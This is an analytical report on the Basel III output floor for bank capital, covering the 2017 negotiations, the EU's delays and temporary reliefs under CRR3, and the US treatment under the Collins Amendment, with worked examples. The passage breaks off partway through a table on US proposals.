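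By then the gap was fairly small. For the example bank, a 70 percent floor gives RWA of 98 and a 75 percent floor gives 105, a difference of about 7 percent. Stuart Graham, an analyst at Autonomous Research, later estimated that a 72.5 percent floor would raise the total RWA of Europe's 40 largest banks by 14 percent and a 75 percent floor by 17 percent. Most of the cost to European banks therefore came from having a floor anywhere near this level, rather than from the last few percentage points.

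A separate problem was whether the United States would apply a new agreement. Two days before the Luleå meeting, the Trump administration published a plan for financial regulation that reportedly called into question two earlier parts of Basel III, including the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a new set of capital rules for market risk. The French banking federation said the plan cast doubt on whether the United States would follow through, and that "no deal" would be better than a "bad deal". European banks feared accepting a floor that mattered more to them than to American banks while their American competitors escaped the trading rules.

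France held out longest. BusinessMirror, a Philippine newspaper, reported in October 2017 that negotiators had compromised on 72.5 percent, but that this might not satisfy France, "the staunchest opponent of the floor". François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Bank of France, had rejected 75 percent because a floor that high would determine the capital requirement of half of all international banks. The Committee's own figure for 72.5 percent, then unpublished, was about a third of large banks. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, insisted that the rules must not lead to major increases in capital, and said talks would continue in Washington, where central bankers were about to meet.

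The compromise also had critics in the European Parliament, which would have to approve any EU law implementing it. Markus Ferber, a German vice-chair of its economic committee, called it "a rotten one" in Risk.net's *Basel heading for ‘rotten’ compromise, warns EU lawmaker*. According to the article, an American commitment to the trading-book rules was essential to persuade Europe to adopt the floor.

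The governors and heads of supervision approved the package on 7 December 2017 and presented it in Frankfurt. They also postponed the trading-book rules from 2019 to 2022 and supported a review of how strict those rules should be. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) attributes the delay to the need for better computer systems and more technical work, and to the advantage of starting all the reforms together. The delay also meant Europe did not have to apply the trading-book rules in 2019 without knowing whether the United States would.

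Ingves presented 72.5 percent as the result of a negotiation, not a calculation. According to American Banker, he said that some members had wanted a higher floor and others a lower one, and that at the end of such a negotiation "72.5% is a good number. It's a very good number." The impact study could show what each percentage would cost, but not which one was correct, because nobody knows how much of the gap between modelled and standardised figures reflects real differences in risk.

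Felix Hufeld, president of the German supervisor BaFin, was less satisfied. In BaFin's *Basel III*, an article in its 2017 annual report, he says he had not favoured 72.5 percent "or any output floor for that matter", and describes the deal as "right on the limits of what BaFin could accept". He would have refused to sign an agreement that abolished internal models. He says there were repeated attempts to discredit the models completely, and that "we successfully warded off those attempts".

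### Did the EU want the floor?

Reports and statements from the time contradict Arnal and Lannoo's (2026) claim that Europe had been one of the strongest supporters of a firm limit on what banks' models could do. They give no source for the claim, which they use to argue that the EU would now lose authority by weakening the floor. In 2016 the EU's own financial services chief wanted to scrap capital floors, and Germany made preventing a floor a priority. In 2017 France was the floor's leading opponent, the Europeans argued for the lower percentage, and BusinessMirror described the US Federal Reserve as the strongest advocate of a strict floor. Bundesbank (2018) also describes a split, with one side wanting tighter constraints on models.

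Some Europeans supported the floor. Ingves, who is Swedish, promoted it as chairman of the Basel Committee. Mario Draghi of the European Central Bank, who led the group that approved it, publicly defended it as a way to stop banks from using models to cut their capital imprudently. But both were chairing international bodies, and European negotiators argued for a different position.

The EU's position changed after the deal. Arnal and Lannoo cite 2019 advice in which the European Banking Authority recommended adopting the floor at 72.5 percent, and they may have this later support in mind. Their argument about authority does not depend on the disputed history, since European officials approved the agreement in 2017 and asked other countries to apply it faithfully.

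### What survived

The table compares the main proposals of March 2016, as Management Solutions summarises them, with the final terms in the Basel Committee's summary.

| | Proposal, March 2016 | Agreement, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the largest groups (assets above €50bn) | Standardised approach only | Foundation IRB allowed |
| Other large and mid-sized companies | No advanced IRB above €200m of group revenue | No advanced IRB above €500m |
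| Banks and other financial institutions | Standardised approach only | Foundation IRB allowed |
| Equities | Standardised approach only | Standardised approach only |
| Specialised lending | No bank estimates | Foundation and advanced IRB both kept |
| Minimum default probability, companies and mortgages | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Minimum loss given default, mortgages | 10% | 5% |
| Minimum loss given default, unsecured company loans | 25% | 25% |
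| Minimum loss given default, company loans fully secured on property | 15% | 10% |
| Fixed loss given default for unsecured company loans, foundation IRB | 45% | 40% |
| 1.06 scaling factor | Kept | Removed |
| Output floor | 60–90% of the total, or separate floors | 72.5% of the total |
| Phase-in of the output floor | Not yet set | 50% in 2022, rising to 72.5% in 2027 |
| Limit on the floor's effect | Not yet set | Optional 25% cap until 2027 |

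The Committee abandoned its plan for specialised lending and let banks keep part of their models for loans to financial institutions and the largest companies. Equities were the only exposures for which it kept its proposal to remove models completely. Large banks held few equities, and the Committee's impact study estimated that only 0.9 percent of the exposures these banks modelled, mainly equities, would move to the standardised approach.

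The move from advanced to foundation IRB was much larger. The same study projected that the share of large banks' modelled exposures under advanced IRB would fall from 76.6 to 57.8 percent. These figures overstate the change, because the Committee had data only for the original revenue threshold of €200 million, not the final €500 million.

For these loans, the change stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss given default, a major source of disagreement between them. But banks could still estimate the probability of default, for which Plosser and Santos had found better evidence of self-interest.

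The minimum default probability of 0.05 percent does little to correct this. It would have raised only the very lowest estimates in the German study by Behn and colleagues, and would still have left them well below actual default rates.

For mortgages, the final input floor was arguably weaker than the existing rule. The Basel Committee's *LGD Floors* records a December 2009 decision to keep a 10 percent minimum for loss given default on home loans. The 2016 proposal repeated that percentage, and the 2017 agreement cut it to 5 percent. The two rules are not fully comparable, because the old minimum applied to segments of a bank's mortgage book and the new one applies to each loan. But for a uniformly safe portfolio, the new rule permits half the previous risk weight before the output floor is applied.

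Two other changes lowered requirements for almost every bank with credit models. The Committee removed the Basel II requirement that banks multiply their IRB risk-weighted assets by 1.06, which reduces those assets by 5.7 percent. It also cut the fixed loss given default on unsecured loans to non-financial companies from 45 to 40 percent. For a bank already on foundation IRB, the two changes together reduce the requirement for such a loan by 16 percent.

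They also reduced the effect of losing advanced IRB. Suppose a bank had estimated a loss given default of 33 percent for an unsecured company loan, the average the Committee had found at advanced IRB banks in 2012. If everything else stayed the same, moving to foundation IRB would have raised the capital requirement by 36 percent on the proposed terms and by 14 percent on the final terms.

Judged against the 60 to 90 percent range proposed in 2016, the output floor was weakened less than most of the other limits, since the agreed figure was only slightly below the midpoint of 75 percent. The Committee's study also found that the new floor would be the tightest requirement for 32.4 percent of large banks, compared with 19.7 percent for the old floor based on Basel I.

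However, applying the floor only to the total made a large difference. For at least three quarters of the large banks, modelled credit risk weights, excluding those for loans to governments, averaged 63 percent or less of the standardised ones. A separate 72.5 percent floor on those modelled loans would therefore have affected most of these banks. A floor on the total affects fewer, because unmodelled items offset some of the low figures and because the leverage ratio is already the tighter limit for some banks.

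The standardised figure used to set the floor also changed. Basel II had given all home mortgages the same standardised weight, so the variation with loan size described earlier was new. The weight for small and mid-sized companies fell from 100 to 85 percent. Hufeld noted that Germany had pushed for this kind of refinement. These changes partly address the complaint that the floor ignores real differences in risk, and they also lower the floor for banks with many such loans.

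Banks' loss estimates for lending to governments had differed widely, but the governors left the treatment of government debt unchanged "until further notice", in the words of the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017).

### Five years of phase-in

The floor was to start at 50 percent in January 2022, rise by five points a year to 70 percent in 2026 and reach 72.5 percent in January 2027. It would not have affected the example bank in 2022, because half of 140 is 70, which is below the bank's own figure of 76. The floor would have raised its RWA to 77 in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025.

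National supervisors could also cap the total increase caused by the floor, not the increase in any one year, at 25 percent of a bank's RWA before the floor. This would have limited the example bank's RWA to 95. The cap would have mattered only in 2026, when the floor would otherwise have required 98. Once the cap ended in 2027, the bank would have had to use the full 101.5.

Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reported that the transition was longer and the final terms less harsh than many had expected. The transition would have ended in 2025 under the draft discussed in Luleå. Under the December timetable, the floor would take full effect twelve years after the Committee first proposed it.

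### What the agreement was expected to cost

The Committee kept its promise on overall capital. For the 71 large banks in its study, the reforms would reduce the minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital by 0.5 percent on average. New credit rules would add 1.4 percent and the output floor 1.9 percent, but the operational risk reform, which replaced banks' models with a standard formula, would subtract 3.0 percent. A smaller effect from the leverage ratio accounts for the rest.

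The change in requirements varied widely among these banks. For the middle half, it ranged from a 7.5 percent reduction to a 12.9 percent increase. Among the 27 banks that regulators consider most important to the global system, the average requirement fell by 1.4 percent, but the median bank faced an increase of 9.7 percent. A few very large banks with falling requirements must have pulled the average down.

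The banks that fell short of the new requirements would need another €27.6 billion of common equity, or €90.7 billion counting all kinds of capital. As the Reuters column pointed out, €27.6 billion was only 14 percent of the large banks' profits in the second half of 2015, though the banks with shortfalls had not necessarily earned those profits. The study used balance sheets from the end of 2015 and assumed that banks would not respond to the rules. The Committee expected the actual effect to be smaller because of this assumption and the long phase-in.

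European banks faced a much larger increase. Fontana's *Results of EBA's impact assessment of new Basel III prudential rules* reports the European Banking Authority's estimates for 148 banks in 17 EU countries. Their minimum Tier 1 requirement would rise by 12.9 percent, and they would need €39.7 billion more capital, including €17.5 billion of common equity. The floor would be the binding constraint for 20.5 percent of the banks.

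If requirements rose this much in Europe while the global average for large banks barely moved, they must have fallen at many large banks elsewhere. According to the Committee's study, one reason is that some countries' existing rules for modelled loans were already stricter than the new standard. The promise not to raise capital significantly held for the world as a whole, but European governments could fairly say it had not held for their banks. The Bundesbank still thought German banks could manage, given their capital and the long transition. On the day of the deal, the European Commission announced that its version of the rules would take account of European banks' particular circumstances.

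## How did the European Union delay and soften the floor?

In 2024, the European Parliament and the member states' governments finished writing the 2017 agreement into EU law, on a proposal from the European Commission. Their regulation, CRR3, keeps the 72.5 percent figure but applies it in full three years later than the governors had agreed. Until the end of 2032, it also lets banks use lower standardised risk weights for some loans when calculating the floor. But CRR3 is stricter than the Basel text for subsidiaries of banking groups.

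### A floor under only some requirements

In 2019, the European Banking Authority advised the Commission to adopt the floor at 72.5 percent. Some Europeans were already looking for ways to adopt it formally while avoiding most of its effect. The agency warned that certain readings of the Basel text would amount to a "circumvention" of the agreement, according to *Parallel lines* in the trade publication Risk.net.

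The best known of these ideas was the "parallel stack". On top of the Basel requirements, EU authorities add their own, such as extra capital that a supervisor sets for an individual bank. Under the parallel stack, a bank would calculate its required capital twice, first by applying only the Basel requirements to its floored RWA, and then by applying both the Basel and EU requirements to its unfloored RWA. It would have to hold the higher amount.

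The Basel Committee's example bank has modelled RWA of 76, standardised RWA of 140 and a full floor of 101.5. Suppose it faces Basel requirements of 10.5 percent (the 8 percent minimum plus the 2.5 percent buffer) and EU additions of 3 percent.

| | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 13.5% × 76 | 10.3 |
| Floor applied to all requirements | 13.5% × 101.5 | 13.7 |
| Parallel stack | the higher of 10.5% × 101.5 and 13.5% × 76 | 10.7 |

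A floor applied to all requirements raises the bank's required capital by a third, while the parallel stack raises it by 4 percent. An ordinary floor of about 56 percent would have the same effect as the parallel stack. If the EU additions were slightly above 3.5 percent, the floor would not raise this bank's required capital at all under the parallel stack.

*Transposition of output floor in EU law* (2021), a memorandum in favour of the parallel stack, called it "pragmatic and legally-sound" and argued that it would honour the EU's mandate to avoid a significant increase in capital requirements. That mandate was difficult for the Commission to meet, because the European Banking Authority had expected the whole package to raise European banks' minimum requirements by 12.9 percent. According to MLex's *EU banks may still get output floor capital exemption* (2021), a document from the Commission's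 financial services department acknowledged that banks could use aggressive models to reduce their requirements under a parallel stack, but officials were still considering the idea in January 2021.

The banks lost their argument for the parallel stack when the Commission dropped it from its October 2021 proposal. Under CRR3, a bank applies all its requirements and buffers to the floored figure. For the example bank, the parallel stack would have been worth far more than the few percentage points negotiators fought over in 2017.

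### Three more years

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the group that oversees the Basel Committee had already postponed the start of the floor by a year, to January 2023, and its completion to January 2028. The Commission's proposal, which came only fourteen months before the new starting date, would have the EU start two years later still, in January 2025.

Supervisors objected to the departures from Basel. In November 2022, while Parliament was still working on the bill, Andrea Enria and Luis de Guindos of the European Central Bank and José Manuel Campa, chair of the European Banking Authority, published a joint appeal urging lawmakers to keep to the agreement. CRR3 nevertheless includes the later dates and the temporary reliefs.

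| Year | Basel timetable, 2017 | Basel timetable after the pandemic delay | EU timetable | Example bank's RWA in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | none | none | 76 |
| 2023 | 55% | 50% | none | 76 |
| 2024 | 60% | 55% | none | 76 |
| 2025 | 65% | 60% | 50% | 76 |
| 2026 | 70% | 65% | 55% | 77 |
| 2027 | 72.5% | 70% | 60% | 84 |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 65% | 91 |
| 2029 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70% | 98 |
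| From 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 101.5 |

The floor did not affect the example bank's RWA in 2025 and raises it by only 1.3 percent in 2026. Most of the increase comes between 2027 and 2030. CRR3 also keeps the optional 25 percent cap on the floor's effect until the end of 2029.

So when the EU reopened the rule in 2026, it had hardly affected a bank like this one. The argument was about capital the bank would need later, and nobody could yet observe whether the full floor reduced lending.

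### The temporary reliefs in Article 465

Article 465 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as amended by CRR3, sets out the floor's phase-in and reliefs for particular kinds of exposure. The reliefs reduce the standardised figure to which banks apply the 72.5 percent, without changing the percentage itself.

The relief for companies applies to those without an external credit rating, which most European companies lack because they borrow from banks instead of selling bonds. For the floor calculation, Article 465 lets a bank give a loan to such a company a weight of 65 percent instead of the usual 100 if the bank estimates the company's default probability at no more than 0.5 percent.

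Under the Basel formula, a loan to a company at exactly that limit has a modelled risk weight of about 62 percent, assuming the 40 percent loss given default that foundation IRB prescribes and a maturity of two and a half years. Without the relief, the floor on a portfolio of such loans would be 72.5 percent, and the bank would need more capital than its models indicate. With the relief, the floor would be 47 percent and would have no effect.

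There is a reasonable case for distinguishing strong companies from weak ones, but this relief does so using banks' own estimates of default probability, and the floor exists because banks' estimates may be too low. A bank that lowers its estimate of a company's default probability from 0.6 to 0.5 percent reduces the modelled weight a little and the standardised weight by 35 percent. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied had understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest.

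The mortgage relief has a firmer test. EU rules give a standardised risk weight of 20 percent to the part of a home loan below 55 percent of the property's value. Article 465 lets member states allow banks to use 10 percent when calculating the floor. A smaller discount, which shrinks from 2030, applies to the part between 55 and 80 percent. France adopted the option by an order of 3 December 2024, four weeks before CRR3 took effect.

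Slides by the French bank supervisor, the ACPR (2025), set out the conditions. Each year a bank must send its supervisor a file showing that its losses over the previous eight years were low enough. Losses on the part of the loans below 55 percent of the property's value must have been less than 0.25 percent of the amount outstanding. The bank must also be able to both seize the home and pursue the borrower for the debt. A record of losses is harder to distort than a forecast. But eight years can pass without a serious fall in house prices, and the record is then a poor guide to how the bank would fare in one.

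The other, more technical reliefs cover derivatives and securitisation. Under the standardised approach, a bank estimates what the other party to a derivatives contract might come to owe it and multiplies the estimate by 1.4. Banks that model these exposures may temporarily use a multiplier of 1 in the floor calculation, which makes the exposure 29 percent smaller. The securitisation relief applies when a bank holds a slice of a pool of loans that it or another lender has packaged for investors. The standardised formula adds a surcharge to the capital for such slices, and Article 465 temporarily halves the factor that determines the surcharge.

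Together, the two main reliefs could cut the example bank's standardised total from 140 to 110. This would happen if half of asset class A, which has standardised RWA of 80, consisted of loans to unrated companies that qualify for the 65 percent weight, and asset class B, which has standardised RWA of 32, consisted of mortgages that qualify for 10 percent instead of 20. The company loans would then count for 26 instead of 40, and the mortgages for 16 instead of 32.

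The floor would now have no effect on this bank until 2029. From 2030 it would raise the bank's RWA to 79.75, compared with 101.5 without the reliefs. Lowering the floor to 57 percent would have the same result. A bank with fewer qualifying loans would gain less, but the example shows that a law can keep a 72.5 percent floor and still remove most of its effect.

The reliefs for companies and mortgages also put banks that do not use models at a disadvantage. A bank that uses only the standardised approach must give a strong unrated company a risk weight of 100 percent, while a competitor with approved models can give the same company 65 percent in its floor calculation, which is supposed to follow the standardised approach.

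Both reliefs end on 31 December 2032. But the law provides for the European Banking Authority to evaluate each measure, and Arnal and Lannoo note that the EU could then extend them by up to four years, to the end of 2036. With the full extension, some European banks would first face the complete floor nineteen years after the Basel agreement.

### Where the EU went further than Basel

In 2021 the Commission proposed to apply the floor to each banking group as a whole, as the Basel text does. Many member states objected and wanted each bank within a group to apply it as well, according to Risk.net's *EU lawmakers’ demand for local capital floors alarms banks*. Bankers said applying it to each bank would raise requirements overall.

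They were right that applying the floor to each bank separately can produce higher RWA than applying it to the whole group. Suppose a group owns a mortgage bank with modelled RWA of 20 and standardised RWA of 60, and a business lender that has no models and so has RWA of 60 either way. The group's modelled total is 80 and its standardised total is 120, so a 72.5% floor on the group gives RWA of 87. If each bank applies the floor separately, the mortgage bank has RWA of 43.5 and the business lender stays at 60. The total rises to 103.5 because the business lender's unmodelled loans no longer offset the mortgage bank's low risk weights.

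The governments prevailed, and CRR3 applies the floor to groups and to the individual banks within them. A Commission staff paper, *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), explains their reasons. The EU has no common deposit insurance, so a country that hosts a foreign bank's subsidiary may have to pay if the subsidiary fails. Host countries wanted to be sure that local banks held enough capital of their own. They also feared that a troubled parent company would take capital out of its subsidiaries and leave local depositors and taxpayers exposed.

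A member state may exempt a bank from the separate calculation only if the bank's parent is in the same country and applies the floor to the whole group. The staff paper calls the separate calculation "deliberate EU gold-plating", meaning that the EU chose to add it to the international standard. Europe was divided over the floor. Banks and the Commission wanted it to apply only at group level, but governments that worried about paying for failed subsidiaries wanted it to apply more widely.

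### How the floor came back onto the agenda

CRR3 required the Commission to assess the competitiveness of EU banks in 2028, but the Commission did so two years early. It had announced a report on the subject in March 2025, when the floor had applied for less than three months. It held workshops in September and November and met banks' representatives in December. Arnal and Lannoo attribute the earlier date to public pressure from banks in early 2026, but the Commission had made the decision before then.

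The formal consultation ran from 11 February to 19 April 2026 and received 227 replies. The Commission asked about the level of the floor, whether to prolong the temporary reliefs or make them permanent, and whether to apply the floor only to groups. Banking associations broadly wanted the reliefs to continue. *Competitiveness in the banking sector* (2026), a January paper from the German banking association Bankenverband, had already listed their continuation as a "quick fix" for that year.

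The central banks and EU-level supervisors were less enthusiastic. The European Banking Authority wanted to maintain the banking system's level of capital, deepen the single market and simplify some requirements, according to Agence Europe's *European Banking Authority sets out its priorities for strengthening competitiveness*. Arnal and Lannoo describe a similar reply from the Eurosystem, the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks. It found no evidence that capital requirements had hampered lending, and argued that integration and scale would make banks more competitive.

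Governments were divided. Agence Europe's *Madrid, Paris and Rome say competitiveness of banking sector depends on rules* reports that Spain, France and Italy jointly asked the EU to reconsider applying the floor to subsidiaries. They also wanted the Commission to be able to change banking rules temporarily in certain areas through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these acts itself, and Parliament or the governments can only accept or block them, so the Commission could grant relief without a full legislative negotiation.

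The Dutch finance ministry and De Nederlandsche Bank, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, replied jointly in *Proposals by the Netherlands to simplify the banking regulatory and supervisory framework*. They too wanted simpler rules and more competitive banks, so Dutch supervisors were not defending every existing rule when they later resisted changing the floor.

### The Commission's promise of July 2026

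On 17 July 2026 the European Commission published its conclusions in a communication with the same title as the staff paper. The Commission promised to "make clear proposals regarding the output floor" and the temporary reliefs for unrated companies and mortgages, but did not say what it would propose. It reported only that respondents disagreed about the floor's percentage, the treatment of subsidiaries, which risks the floor should cover and how it should interact with the standardised risk weights.

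The Commission saw arguments for and against the reliefs. It would consider removing the need for an external rating so that strong unrated companies could borrow more easily. But companies might then have less reason to get a rating, which would leave banks and bond investors with less information about them and slow the growth of European bond markets. The Commission also wrote that more mortgage lending could push up house prices where homes are scarce, which would defeat the purpose of the extra lending.

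The accompanying staff paper is more favorable to the banks. It reports the complaint that the floor will determine the requirements of too many banks, and cites a European Banking Authority finding that the floor or the leverage ratio will constrain nearly 80 percent of EU banks once the rules are complete. Some of those banks are constrained by the leverage ratio, so a lower floor would not help them. The paper also cites more recent research by the European Central Bank's supervisors, who expect the floor to constrain about 20 of the 111 large banks they directly supervise, or fewer than one in five.

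The staff paper also cites the uneven application of Basel III abroad, including an American proposal without an output floor. In *Questions and answers on the Report*, the Commission denied that simplification meant "weaker rules or deregulation", and said it would adopt its legislative proposals by the first quarter of 2027.

Finance ministers took up the report after the summer. *Competitiveness in the European Banking Sector*, a discussion note for their working lunch, asked them whether the coming package should focus on resilience, competitiveness or the financing of the economy, and envisaged a further discussion in October. By then, Wilkes (2026) had already described the package, in *EU’s plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles*, as large and controversial, and possibly too shapeless to produce quick results.

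### France against Finland and the Netherlands

The ACPR, the French regulator, took the clearest position of any supervisor. Wilkes (2026) reported in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* that in October it was calling for permanent changes to the floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resisted the push for capital relief. France had also been the floor's leading opponent in 2017, so its position had changed little. The ACPR's position is hard to reconcile with the Eurosystem's reply to the consultation, because the ACPR is attached to the Bank of France, which belongs to the Eurosystem.

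On 1 December, Alexander (2026) reported in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* an ACPR deputy head's view that supervisors had already dealt with the variability in risk weights. The official attributed this to repairs to credit risk models and to TRIM, the European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models between 2016 and 2021. If so, the floor would have lost much of its purpose. Arnal and Lannoo, however, conclude from the variability that remained after TRIM that supervisors need a floor as well as such reviews.

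By November, the European Banking Authority, which had defended the agreement in 2019, was looking for ways to make the capital rules more competitive. *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the agency intended to advise on revisions before the end of the year. The agency may not have changed its mind, since its April reply had combined steady capital levels with simpler requirements. Its advice will matter because the agency also has to evaluate the temporary reliefs.

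### What each option would save

Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that if the law stays as it is, EU banks' risk-weighted assets would rise by about €500 billion by 2033, or 8 percent on average. Banks would need €40 billion more capital to meet the 8 percent minimum ratio, and more still to meet buffers. The year 2033 is the first without the reliefs for companies and mortgages, unless the EU extends them.

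Making the temporary reliefs permanent would reduce risk-weighted assets in 2033 by more than the other options that Walker (2026) compared in *Rewriting the output floor*. The French banking federation estimated in *Rétablir la compétitivité bancaire pour augmenter la capacité de financement de l'UE* (2026) that its proposals would eventually reduce the capital French banks need by €42 billion and allow €496 billion of lending. It attributed €308 billion of this lending to a permanent 10 percent risk weight for mortgages and €170 billion to a permanent 65 percent risk weight for unrated companies.

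These are a lobby group's estimates, and the larger ones are for how much banks could lend, which may be more than they would lend. They imply that every euro of capital supports almost €12 of new loans, but a bank could instead pay the capital out to shareholders, or might not find enough creditworthy borrowers. Still, the breakdown shows where French banks' interest lies, since the two reliefs, which already exist in temporary form, make up 96 percent of the claimed lending capacity.

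According to Risk.net's *Europe’s banks can’t agree on how to fix the output floor*, some large banks want to exclude market risk from the floor, while others would rather have larger savings from their credit models. The example bank, whose market risk is 2 on its own model and 4 on the standardised approach, shows why their interests differ.

| | Market risk inside the floor | Market risk outside the floor |
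|---|---|---|
| Bank with a market risk model | 101.5 | 98.6 + 2 = 100.6 |
| Same bank without the model | 101.5 | 98.6 + 4 = 102.6 |

In the right-hand column, 98.6 is 72.5 percent of the other standardised RWA, which total 136. Taking market risk out of the floor would help the bank if it had a trading model and hurt it if it did not, because the floor counts unmodelled assets at less than their full weight.

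The table also shows that while market risk is inside the floor, the bank's total is 101.5 with or without a trading model, so the bank has no capital incentive to build one. The Commission's staff paper criticises this lack of incentive because developing such models can improve a bank's risk management.

Applying the floor only at group level would mainly help groups that own model-using subsidiaries in other EU countries, and would do nothing for a bank without subsidiaries. In the earlier example, it would reduce the two banks' combined RWA from 103.5 to 87. Banks therefore disagree because their businesses differ, which makes a broad extension of the reliefs the easiest demand for them to agree on.

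### Dates on which to fight again

Politicians have to revisit a temporary relief to decide whether to let it lapse, whereas a permanent rule stays in place until somebody persuades the Commission to propose a change. CRR3 created several occasions to revisit the floor: the competitiveness review due in 2028, the end of the 25 percent cap in 2029, the last step of the phase-in in 2030, and the expiry of the main reliefs at the end of 2032. If the EU uses the four-year extension, there will be another in 2036.

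The reliefs also changed the baseline for measuring an increase in capital. Under the 2017 timetable, the full floor would have applied to European banks from January 2027, without the EU's special weights. The French federation takes those special weights as its starting point and presents their expiry as a loss of lending capacity. For the example bank with many qualifying loans, the end of the reliefs would immediately raise RWA by 27 percent, from 79.75 to 101.5. The size of that jump is an argument for another extension, although it arises only because the earlier relief was so generous.

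The reasons for the reliefs may still hold in 2032. If few companies have external ratings by then, banks can repeat the argument they made in 2021. The relief for unrated companies gives them little reason to get a rating, because a strong company's loan qualifies for the lower risk weight without one.

The Commission has repeatedly given banks temporary relief from the EU's new market risk rules. It postponed the rules twice, until January 2027, citing delays in the United States and the United Kingdom. In June 2026 it adopted a third measure to soften their effect until the end of 2029. Spain, France and Italy cited this approach as a model for other areas of bank regulation.

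The expiry dates give the floor's defenders one advantage, because the reliefs end and the full floor applies if Parliament and the governments cannot agree on a new law. By contrast, the old floor based on Basel I was itself temporary, and regulators had to extend it in 2009 to keep it in force. Finnish and Dutch supervisors therefore do not need a majority for a new law, as long as their governments can help to block one.

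There is little time left to change the phase-in, but more to change the reliefs. CRR3 took a little over three years to go from proposal to application. If the Commission publishes its proposals in March 2027 and they take as long, the new rules will apply from about the middle of 2030. By then the floor will have reached 72.5 percent, but the reliefs for companies and mortgages will have more than two years left.

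## What did the United States and other countries do with the floor?

American negotiators pushed for a high floor in 2017, but the United States has never adopted one. Its regulators proposed a floor in 2023 but left it out of the plan they now expect to finalise. Europeans who want relief from the floor cite that omission, though the same plan would abolish the credit models that the floor is meant to restrain. Large American banks already gained little from those models because Congress limited their effect in 2010.

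### A floor of 100 percent

The limit is Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 crisis, and is usually called the Collins Amendment. It makes the capital requirements that apply to banks generally the minimum for large banks too, and it bars regulators from going below the general requirements that were in force in July 2010. Because American banks generally use the standardised approach, that approach became the minimum. *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, explains that the largest and most internationally active banks calculate their capital under both the standardised approach and the "advanced approaches", the American rules for internal models, and must meet whichever requirement is stricter.

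For the Basel Committee's example bank, the Collins Amendment would be stricter than the output floor. The current American standardised approach has no charge for operational risk, and both American methods use the same modelled figure for market risk. The bank's standardised risk-weighted assets would therefore be 124 for credit risk plus 2 for market risk, or 126. The bank would have to use this figure instead of the 76 from its models, so a Basel floor of 101.5 would make no difference.

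Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the regulators' June 2025 figures for the nine banks that must do both calculations, alongside the result of the method regulators proposed in March 2026. Eight are the American banks that regulators consider globally important, and the ninth is another large, internationally active bank.

| RWA, $ billion | Current standardised approach | Current advanced approaches | March 2026 proposal |
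|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 7,235 | 4,890 | 6,165 |
| Operational risk | none | 1,745 | 927 |
| Derivative valuation (CVA) risk | none | 280 | 207 |
| Market risk | 453 | 453 | 546 |
| Total, after small deductions | 7,673 | 7,362 | 7,820 |

CVA risk is the risk that a derivatives contract loses value because the other party becomes less creditworthy.

Credit risk is 32 percent lower under the models than under the standardised approach, which exceeds the 27.5 percent reduction that the output floor allows on a bank's total. But the models for operational risk add so much that the total is only 4 percent lower than the standardised one. Even that reduction makes little difference under the Collins Amendment, because the models almost never determine the requirement. The standardised approach requires the nine banks to hold $858 billion of common equity, and using the more binding result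 at each bank raises the sum only to $860 billion.

This meant American negotiators could demand an output floor that would barely affect their own banks. A 72.5 percent floor would exceed the Collins minimum only if the new Basel standardised figure were at least 38 percent higher than the existing American one. The method proposed in 2026 gives a total only 1.9 percent higher. A 75 percent floor would have affected American banks little more, while analysts expected it to add 17 percent to the RWA of Europe's largest banks. The American position was not hypocritical, since Congress had already imposed a stricter limit at home.

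### The 2023 proposal and the campaign against it

In July 2023 the three federal bank regulators proposed their version of the final Basel III rules, known to American bankers as the "Basel III endgame". The proposal would have ended the use of internal models for credit and operational risk at every bank with at least $100 billion of assets. These banks could have used models only for market risk, and the 72.5 percent floor would have limited the models' effect on the total. Large banks would also have had to keep doing the old standardised calculation. Debevoise suggests that the regulators may have thought the Collins Amendment required this.

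The proposal was stricter than Basel in several places. It added 20 percentage points to the Basel risk weights for home mortgages and 10 points to those for other retail loans. A mortgage for between 60 and 80 percent of the property's value would have had a risk weight of 50 percent instead of 30. The regulators estimated that the affected banks' common equity requirements would rise by 16 percent in total, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

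Banks responded with an unusually public campaign. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, ran television advertisements, some during American football games, warning that households and small businesses would pay for the rules. Pension funds and investment companies objected too, saying that the proposal would make lending to unlisted companies more expensive because it reserved a favourable 65 percent risk weight for companies with listed securities. Other critics said the regulators had published too little economic analysis and had ignored the overlap with the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, which already require capital for some of the same risks.

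The banks also prepared for a possible lawsuit. In September 2023, their trade associations wrote to the regulators that the proposal broke the law on federal rulemaking because it relied on data and analysis the public could not see. They never had to sue over it because no final rule followed. In December 2024, several of the same associations sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests.

The regulators were divided. Michelle Bowman at the Federal Reserve and Travis Hill at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) voted against the proposal. Both later took charge of replacing it, Bowman as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and Hill as chairman of the FDIC.

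### From 16 percent to less than nothing

Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post at the time, announced a softer plan in September 2024. It would have reduced the extra weights for mortgages and retail loans and exempted banks with less than $250 billion of assets from most of the changes. The estimated increase for the globally important banks was 9 percent. The regulators had not formally proposed the plan when the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

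In March 2026 US regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and published a new one. Only the nine banks that now do both calculations would have to use the new proposal's "expanded risk-based approach", a single set of mostly standardised calculations. The Federal Reserve approved the new proposal by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

| Version | Banks in the estimate | Change in required common equity |
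|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | All affected bank holding companies | +16% |
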